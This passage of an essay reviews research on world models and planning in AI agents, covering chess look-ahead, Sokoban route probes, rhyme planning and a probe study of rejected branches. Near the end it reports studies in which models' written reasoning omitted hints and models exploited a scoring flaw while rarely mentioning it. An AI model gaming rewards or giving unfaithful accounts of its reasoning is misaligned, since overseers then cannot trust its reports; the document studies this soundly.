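The further premise is that some inner state carries the recovered probability and that the agent's choices depend on it. An experimenter could test this by changing the state from 0.7 to 0.4. If the premise holds, the switching point should move from 7 to 4 for ten presses and from 70 to 40 for a hundred. In the list, as in the lookup table, changing an entry alters only one choice. Richens and colleagues warn that this kind of test risks circular reasoning, because requiring an agent to respond well to such changes comes close to assuming that it has a causal model of the world. This is less of a problem for an experiment, which the list would fail, than for a proof that takes the response as a premise. Researchers who work on trained networks do intervene in this way.

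The theorem also recovers the real probabilities, not the agent's estimate of them. An agent that planned carefully with a false estimate of 0.4 would choose badly and might not meet the theorem's conditions. Richens and colleagues can recover the agent's estimate by assuming instead that it does well by the standard of its own model, but this assumes that it has a model. Since a representation must be able to misrepresent, cases in which the agent's estimate is wrong would be the most useful for showing that it has a representation and not just a well-adapted policy, and the original theorem leaves them out.

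Wentworth's result therefore best supports the case for inner representation, because it puts the information in a memory that the agent uses. The result of Richens and colleagues supports a weaker conclusion, that an agent able to pursue many long sequences of goals must have a policy that reflects the consequences of its actions. Supporters of inner representation still have to show that the agent works out those consequences from some inner state.

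Richens and colleagues present their theorem as an answer to Brooks's idea that the world is its own best model. In one respect it is a good answer, because the agent must choose between the lamp and the bell before it presses the ignition, so it can't wait to learn from the world how the burner behaves. An opponent can accept the mathematics and still say that learning has shaped the agent's dispositions to fit the burner but that none of them represents it. The theorem also has little bearing on Brooks's own robots, because avoiding walls in an office does not require competence at goals of depth 201.

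Interpretivists can read the theorems as showing when an observer can make an ascription. Virgo and colleagues prove that an observer can always make one for a good regulator, but has a wide choice of which to make. The result of Richens and colleagues leaves the observer much less freedom, because anyone who knows the agent's goals and sees enough of its choices will put the probability that the burner lights at roughly 0.7. That gives an interpretivist good reason to say that the agent expects the burner to light about seven times in ten, even if the agent only uses a list.

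## World models and stated plans in artificial agents

Researchers can record all the activity inside a trained network and change any part of it, which they can't do with a raven. This lets them look for a model of the future directly instead of inferring one from competent behaviour. A model may be *decodable*, meaning that researchers can read it out of the network's activity. The network may *use* the model to choose what to do, and it may *report* the model by writing a plan or forecast. A decodable model is only an explanatory representation until somebody shows that the network uses it. A reported model is a communicative representation, whatever goes on inside the network.

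### Agents built with a world model

Some designers build agents to plan with a learned model. MuZero, which DeepMind published in 2020, is the best-known early example. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) says that MuZero applies Monte Carlo tree search to a model of its environment and selects the actions with the best long-run consequences. The model predicts only what the search needs, such as how good a line of play will turn out to be, and does not have to predict what a chessboard will look like after a move.

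Two systems from 2025 use their world models at different times, one while acting and the other during training. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran et al., 2025) describes a network trained on more than a million hours of internet video, and then on about 62 hours of robot recordings to learn the effects of a robot arm's movements. The robot uses this model for model predictive control to reach a goal shown in a photograph. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, which learned a model of the video game Minecraft from recorded play and then practised inside that model until it could obtain diamonds in the real game. When Dreamer 4 plays, it relies on what it learned from that practice and does not search through possible futures.

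These agents clearly contain a model, because their designers built one in. Elsewhere, the term "world model" is much vaguer. In *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, Zhu (2026) notes that people use it for video generators, learned simulators and models that predict observations and actions together, and that even an action policy can count as implicitly containing one.

Zhu connects these uses through probability. A policy, a forward model and an inverse model, which infers the action from its result, all follow from one joint distribution over actions and outcomes. Suppose a log covers 100 evenings in the stone house. The heater ran on 50 of them, and the room was warm at dawn after 40 of those. The heater stayed off on the other 50, and the room was warm after 15. In this log, the policy is the probability of running the heater, which is 0.5. The forward model gives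 the probability of a warm room, which is 0.8 with the heater on and 0.3 with it off. The inverse model gives the probability that the heater had been on if the room was warm, which is 40/55, or about 0.73.

The forward model is reliable only if the householder did not use the weather to decide which evenings to run the heater. If she ran it only on the coldest nights, the log might show colder rooms when it was on. A network trained on the log would predict correctly if she kept the same habits, but incorrectly if she changed them.

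Some "world models" do not represent the future. In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) gave a language model sentences such as "The cup is above the table" and decoded the objects' relative positions from its activity. Within a small part of the activity space, the directions for "above" and "below" were nearly opposite. The researchers define a spatial world model as a description of where objects are and deliberately leave out movement, so such a model does not predict how the world will change or what an action would do.

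### Board positions and impossible streets

The best-known early evidence from a network trained without a built-in model comes from the board game Othello. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a language model, Othello-GPT, on lists of legal moves, without showing it the board or giving it the rules. They could still read from the model's activity which squares were empty and which player's pieces occupied the others, using a probe, a small decoder trained to extract a property from a network's activity. When they changed the activity to match a different position, the model's predictions of legal moves changed to fit that position.

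Othello-GPT therefore has a decodable representation of the board and uses it. Sion (2026), in *Before the Choice*, distinguishes representing the current board from representing the positions that unselected moves would lead to. A network could track the current position perfectly and still choose moves by rules of thumb.

A system can predict well without a coherent model even of the present. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa et al., 2024) examined language models trained on turn-by-turn directions from taxi rides in Manhattan. The models nearly always proposed a turn that was possible at that point. But two routes to the same corner should allow the same continuations, and the models often treated them differently. The street map reconstructed from the models' outputs included impossible streets, some of which ran over others. One model that had reached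 nearly every destination failed about a third of the time once occasional detours were forced on it.

The taxi models resemble the fixed schedule in the room example, which worked until the gust moved. They handled ordinary journeys well despite having a badly wrong map, which shows why theorems about competent agents need such demanding conditions.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that normally combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network without the search. The network takes in one position and gives a probability for each legal move. It still reaches a rating above 2600 on the chess website Lichess.

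Jenner and colleagues selected about 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker version did not. In one of them, White gives up a knight on g6, a black pawn takes it, and White's rook moves to h4 and delivers checkmate. The network keeps separate activity for each of the 64 squares. They could therefore ask what it stores on h4, where the rook will land on the third move, while it is still choosing the first. (They count each player's turn as one move.)

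Their main method was *activation patching*. They ran the network on a puzzle and on a slightly altered version, for example with one piece added or removed. They chose alterations that greatly changed the network's answer but hardly affected the weaker network's, so the difference was likely to involve more than simple rules of thumb. They then copied the activity for one square from the altered run into the original run and measured how much less the network favoured the correct first move.

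In the tenth layer, patching the third move's destination lowered the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect in each puzzle among 61 other squares, which excluded the altered square and the first move's destination, averaged only 0.55. That would reduce a probability of 50% to about 37%.

Jenner and colleagues also found that information seems to travel from the later move to the earlier one. One attention head, a part of the network that passes information between squares, often passed information from the third move's destination to the first move's. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting that single connection to zero reduced the network's support for the correct first move by at least as much as a fall from 50% to 18%. Other heads follow the way particular pieces move. When the researchers stopped the relevant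 ones from passing on information from the third move's destination, support for the correct first move fell at least as far in 60% of the longer puzzles.

A probe identified the third move's destination with 92% accuracy. A probe trained the same way on a network with random connections reached only 15%, so the first probe could not have been solving the puzzles by itself.

Together these results are good evidence that the network uses information about a future move, but they do not show that it compares different lines of play. Jenner and colleagues did not claim that it looks ahead in every position. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) extends the work to the fifth and seventh moves and presents evidence that the network considers several branches. The paper's probe was much less accurate for the seventh move, which seemed to be near the network's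 limit, and the results depended heavily on the type of puzzle.

Although nobody wrote a look-ahead procedure into the network, it learned to imitate the results of earlier look-ahead searches. Those searches used the rules of chess to work through continuations.

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found that the network can look ahead correctly and still play the wrong move. They decoded the move each layer would produce if it were the last. In many puzzles, a middle layer gave the right move but the final output did not. They collected 8,648 of these *forgotten puzzles* and repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests on them. Information about the future moves was still present and affected the probability of the correct move.

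In the forgotten puzzles, something later in the network overrode the correct move. That move usually began a sacrifice, and in 68% of cases the network replaced it with a quiet move. Sandmann and colleagues found that the late layers increasingly favoured safe play. When they shifted the activity away from this preference, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. In 97% of them, the part of the network that estimates the chance of winning had already rated the position after the correct move above the position after the move the network played.

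An observer who saw only the moves would conclude that the network had not predicted the checkmate. So behaviour is weak evidence about an agent's forecasts, whether or not it succeeds. The result also makes it harder to say what it means for a representation to guide action, because a representation can influence a choice without determining it.

### Plans in a Sokoban agent

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a grid until each is on a target square. The player cannot pull boxes, so pushing one into a corner can make the puzzle impossible to solve. Bush and colleagues studied an agent trained by a model-free method on boards with four boxes. Its network repeats its internal calculation three times before every move, but it has no built-in model of the game or planning procedure.

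They counted the agent as planning only if it formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and let them influence its actions. For each square, they looked for information about the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Either value could also be "never".

Their probes were linear. If g is the activity at a square, the probe gives answer k the score

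w_k · g

where w_k is a list of weights that the probe learns for that answer. The answer with the highest score is the probe's reading. Probes of this kind worked far better on the agent's activity than on its input, a symbolic encoding of the board. Their readings joined up into routes from boxes to targets.

The agent developed its routes over successive calculations, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In some examples it first represented a short route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. When Bush and colleagues made the agent wait for five steps before moving, the decoded plans predicted its later actions better. Earlier work had found that such agents solve more puzzles with extra time, and this agent began to benefit from extra time at about the same point in training as its plans became decodable.

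To test whether the agent used the plans, they built levels with a short route and a long one. They then added probe weights to the activity:

g′ = g + w_k

Adding a probe's weights for answer k, w_k, to the agent's internal state raises the probe's score for that answer by w_k · w_k, which is always positive. The researchers added the weights for "never" along the short route and the weights for a suitable direction at the start of the long one. If the agent relied on these states, it should take the long route even though the board had not changed. The table gives the percentage of levels in which the agent took the long route, for weights from trained probes and for random weights of similar size.

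| Layer changed | Agent's route, trained | Agent's route, random | Box's route, trained | Box's route, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The random weights gave very uneven results from one trial to the next, so the comparison is least reliable for the box's route in the first layer. The other comparisons are strong evidence that the agent uses these states, and a lookup table would fail this kind of test.

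These states represent what the agent will do, so they resemble intentions in Millikan's account, which both direct an action and describe the future. When Bush and colleagues changed the agent's representation to mark the short route "never", the agent made this true by going the other way, as one would expect of a directive. The agent also changes its representation of a route when it finds the route blocked, as one would expect if the representation were a description that turned out to be wrong.

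A critic could object that a route is not yet a model of consequences. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) partly answers this objection by explaining how a similar agent builds its routes. Certain parts of the agent's memory, which the paper calls *path channels*, each represent movement in one direction. Connections between the channels extend a route one square at a time, in the way a push would move a box. The paper describes these connections as part of a learned *transition model*, a model of how each action changes the board. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values that travel back along a route and erase its last few steps, so another route can replace it.

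The researchers tested this account by erasing what the agent remembered from one step to the next. Erasing the 59 path channels cut the proportion of puzzles it solved by 57.6%, whereas erasing the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. Erasing only 37 path channels still cut the proportion solved by 41.3%, so the difference is not only due to the number of channels. In a separate test, the researchers tried to make the agent take a different action by changing the movement channels, and succeeded 88% of the time.

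The memory can also keep a later plan apart from an earlier one. If two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions, one set of channels holds the second box's direction in advance, and another set takes it up only after the first box has gone. Taufeeque and colleagues found similar mechanisms in four other networks they trained separately. They also used their understanding of the mechanism to strengthen the connections that extend a route, which let the agent solve a 40-by-40 level although it had trained only on 10-by-10 boards.

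The Sokoban agent provides some of the clearest evidence of learned foresight in a network that wasn't designed to plan. It represents moves it has not made, revises them when they won't work, and acts differently when someone alters those representations. But Sokoban is an unusually convenient test case, because the network's memory has the same layout as the board and an action changes only nearby squares. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in another kind of network and in a simplified Pac-Man game, but they left open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

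### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model made by Anthropic, sometimes plans the rhyme before writing the second line of a couplet, rather than looking for one only at the end. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

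The researchers traced the model's activity through *features*, patterns that they could match to recognisable concepts. After the model finished the first line but before it began the second, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active, although "rabbit" was still seven words away. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model ended its line with "habit" and changed the words leading up to it. When they instead activated a feature for "green", the model wrote a line that ended sensibly in "green" but no longer rhymed. In a sample of 25 poems, the model ended the line with the word whose feature they had activated about 70% of the time.

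The model chose earlier words that made the planned ending fit, so the feature guided its writing before it reached the last word. This matters because if the feature had affected only the last word, it could have been a preference that had no effect until then. As with the Sokoban agent's routes, the feature seems to be both a forecast of what the model will write and a goal for its writing.

*What's the plan?* (2026) tests this on many models with much simpler methods. It finds that steering a model's activity before the second line can change the later rhyme, for example to one in "-ight". A similar intervention can change the answer to a question, such as "whale". The original result is therefore unlikely to be peculiar to one model or to the complicated method used to trace features. But the paper also notes that rhyming requires only limited planning, since much simpler programs have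 long written acceptable verse.

Anthropic's post *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* calls the poetry result powerful evidence that models "may think on much longer horizons" than one word. The experiments support a horizon of about one line of verse. They don't show that the model planned the third line while writing the second, or that it would plan a week's work in the same way.

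### Before the Choice

The rhyme experiments concern a future that the model goes on to produce. Sion examines whether a model represents futures it rejects, such as what would have happened after B when it chooses A. Hippocampal activity in rats, which sweeps forward down both arms of a maze, inspired the question, but Sion does not assume that a language model works like a hippocampus.

Sion distinguishes three claims that researchers often conflate. *Future-directed content* is information about possible later states. *Prospective computation* is a process that constructs or updates that information. *Causal guidance* is the effect of that information on the choice. Each claim requires its own evidence. A decoder may find a future state that the model never computed, perhaps because the state is easy to recover from the prompt. A model may also compute a future state but base its choice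 on other information, much as the chess network does in a forgotten puzzle.

The experiments used small symbolic worlds. Each prompt described two possible first actions (A and B), the states each would lead to, and the rewards at the end. The model had to answer with one letter. Three models did little better than guessing even when the paths were short, so Sion did not study them further. Gemma-4-31B-it, an open model from Google, answered all 60 short problems correctly and 48 of 60 longer ones.

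Sion first planned to have the probe decode the final state on the rejected branch. But in all 300 trial worlds, that state had the lowest reward printed in the prompt, so a decoder could have found it without following any path. Sion therefore chose the second state on the rejected branch. The probe had to pick it out of six candidates in each of two related worlds, so guessing would get both right about 1 time in 36 (0.028).

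Sion fixed the method in advance and ran the main test once, on 293 pairs of worlds. The probe's accuracy was 0.020. A simple baseline scored 0.195 using seven features of the text and the model's choice, but none of the model's internal activity. The hypothesis that the probe could decode the rejected state better than such baselines failed the test.

Sion then found that the probe worked poorly because it represented each candidate by a fixed code for its label, regardless of the information about it in the prompt. With these codes, the probe could not identify even the states on the chosen branch that were given explicitly in the prompt. Replacing the codes with the model's activity at the point where it processed each label made the states much easier to decode. But the second level contained only two states, one on each branch, so a decoder that identified the chosen state could get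 the other by elimination. A decoder that did this scored 0.818, compared with 0.688 for the one that decoded the rejected state directly.

A third design removed this shortcut. The rejected branch now split into two paths, one to a reward and one to a dead end, and the paired world swapped these outcomes. The chosen branch stayed the same. In the main condition, the model read the candidates' labels before it reached the lines that differed, so its activity for those labels was identical in both worlds. A decoder using only that activity and the model's choice would therefore give the same answer in both worlds and be right exactly half the time. To do better, it would have to use the model's activity just before its answer.

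Sion also corrected the chance level. The original plan counted a pair as a success only if both answers were right, and assumed that guessing would achieve this a quarter of the time. But a decoder that has no information about the right answers and always gives opposite answers in the two worlds will get both right half the time. In a simulation, the original rule classified such a decoder as successful every time. Sion therefore scored each world separately against a chance level of 0.5.

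| What the probe had to identify | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| First state on the chosen branch, from twelve candidates | 0.886 | 0.855 to 0.915 |
| Which path continues on the chosen branch | 0.756 | 0.720 to 0.795 |
| Which path continues on the rejected branch, labels read first | 0.521 | 0.480 to 0.557 |
| Which path continues on the rejected branch, differing lines read first | 0.703 | 0.648 to 0.758 |

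The improved probe passed the checks in the first two rows, which tested whether it could find anything. The third row, the main result, had a p-value of 0.18, so chance alone would produce a score at least that high about 18 times in 100. This part of the work was exploratory. Sion estimated that a new test with 600 groups of worlds would have only about a 35% chance of detecting an effect as small as 0.02, and decided not to run it.

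Sion does not take these results as proof that the model has no representation of the rejected future. They cover one model, one type of problem and one type of probe. Another reason for caution is that the probe did much better when the differing lines came first (fourth row), although in that condition the activity for the labels could already differ between the two worlds.

Another possibility is that the model works out both branches while reading the prompt and keeps only a comparison for its answer. Sion could decode the difference in reward between the branches with an accuracy of about 0.93. That difference would be enough to choose a letter, so the model would have no need to keep every rejected state. Sion also cites Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), who did find information about unused correct continuations inside language models. Sion's experiments tested only for content,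 so prospective computation and causal guidance both remain unsettled for Gemma.

### Structural correspondence and content about the world

In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, Williams (2025) argues that finding a match between the world and something decoded from a language model is not enough to say that the model represents the world.

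The problem of connecting words to things is most serious for models trained only on text. Williams discusses a thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller in which an octopus intercepts telegraph messages between two people on separate islands. It learns the patterns well enough to imitate one of the people, but it has never come across a coconut and cannot connect the word to one. Some philosophers reply that a model's internal states can still match the structure of the world. In language models, for example, the similarities between responses to colour words partly match the similarities between the colours. In another study, activity along one dimension matched the order of historical events.

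Williams answers that such matches are too common to be strong evidence that a system represents the world. Almost any structure corresponds to almost any other if one has enough freedom in pairing their parts. A match could be a coincidence. It could also be a by-product, if the order of events corresponds to a pattern in what people write about them and only the pattern in the writing explains the model's success. A correspondence counts as a representation of the world only if the system exploits it, so that a closer match makes the system more successful at some task. This is close to what Gładziejewski and Miłkowski require of a structural representation.

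It is hard to say what that task would be for text-only models. If it is to predict the next word, matching patterns in text may explain all of their success. Williams still takes seriously the possibility that such models represent the world. One could make the case that they do by finding a task in which success depends on the world, such as giving someone the right date for a meeting, and then showing that distorting the model's internal order of events makes it fail.

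This challenge affects some forecasts more than others. The plan to end a line with "rabbit" concerns text, which the model reads and produces, so it can be about a coming word whether or not the model can represent rabbits. For a forecast of frost, however, evidence that a language model's internal state occurs alongside words about cold would not be enough to show that the state is about tonight's weather.

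### Stated plans as communicative representations

Language models can also write their plans down. If a model running the stone house writes "I will start the heater at ten because frost is likely by two", that sentence is a communicative representation. It can be useful to the householder even if it poorly describes how the model reached its decision.

A model's explanation of how it did a sum can differ from the computation it performed. Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the sum at about 92, while another computed its last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. Together they gave 95. When asked how it had done this, the model described the method taught in schools, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1, which is a correct way to add but not the one it had used. The mismatch is understandable, because the model learned to explain sums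 from people's explanations and learned to calculate them in training, and nothing ensured that the two would agree.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured a similar gap in models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain option. When the hint changed a model's answer to the hinted one, they checked whether the written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%.

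Models trained in settings where a scoring flaw gave high marks to wrong answers learned to exploit the flaw almost every time, but in most settings they mentioned it in fewer than 2% of cases. These models date from early 2025, and the rates may not hold for later ones. The results still show that a model's written reasoning can omit something that influenced its answer. However, an omission is a weaker failure than a false statement, and the experiment examined influences on answers rather than plans for future action.

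A stated plan can also guide action. Each token a language model writes becomes part of its input for the next one. A model can therefore write down intermediate results and use them later, which lets it carry out a calculation too long to complete before writing a single token. An agent that works for hours may keep a written plan and reread it before each action. In such cases the text serves as memory, much like the controller's store between the six o'clock bulletin and the decision at ten.

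Suppose the stone-house model writes a plan at six to start the heater at ten, then reads the plan again at ten. To test whether the plan guides it, the householder can change "ten" to "eleven" in the file and leave the forecast unchanged. If the heater starts at eleven, the written plan guided the action. If it still starts at ten, the model may have worked out the time again from the forecast, and the plan may have served only to inform the householder. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham et al., 2023) used tests of this kind on written reasoning, by inserting mistakes or cutting it short. The effect on the final answers varied widely between tasks.

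A plan can pass this test even if its explanation is false. The model might have chosen ten because it started the heater at ten the night before, and added the remark about frost because it sounded like a good reason. The householder's edit would still move the start to eleven. The plan would then guide the model's next actions but misrepresent why the model made it. If the forecast changed at eight o'clock to a mild night, a model that had relied on the frost should revise the plan, while one that had copied the previous night's time would probably leave it as it was.
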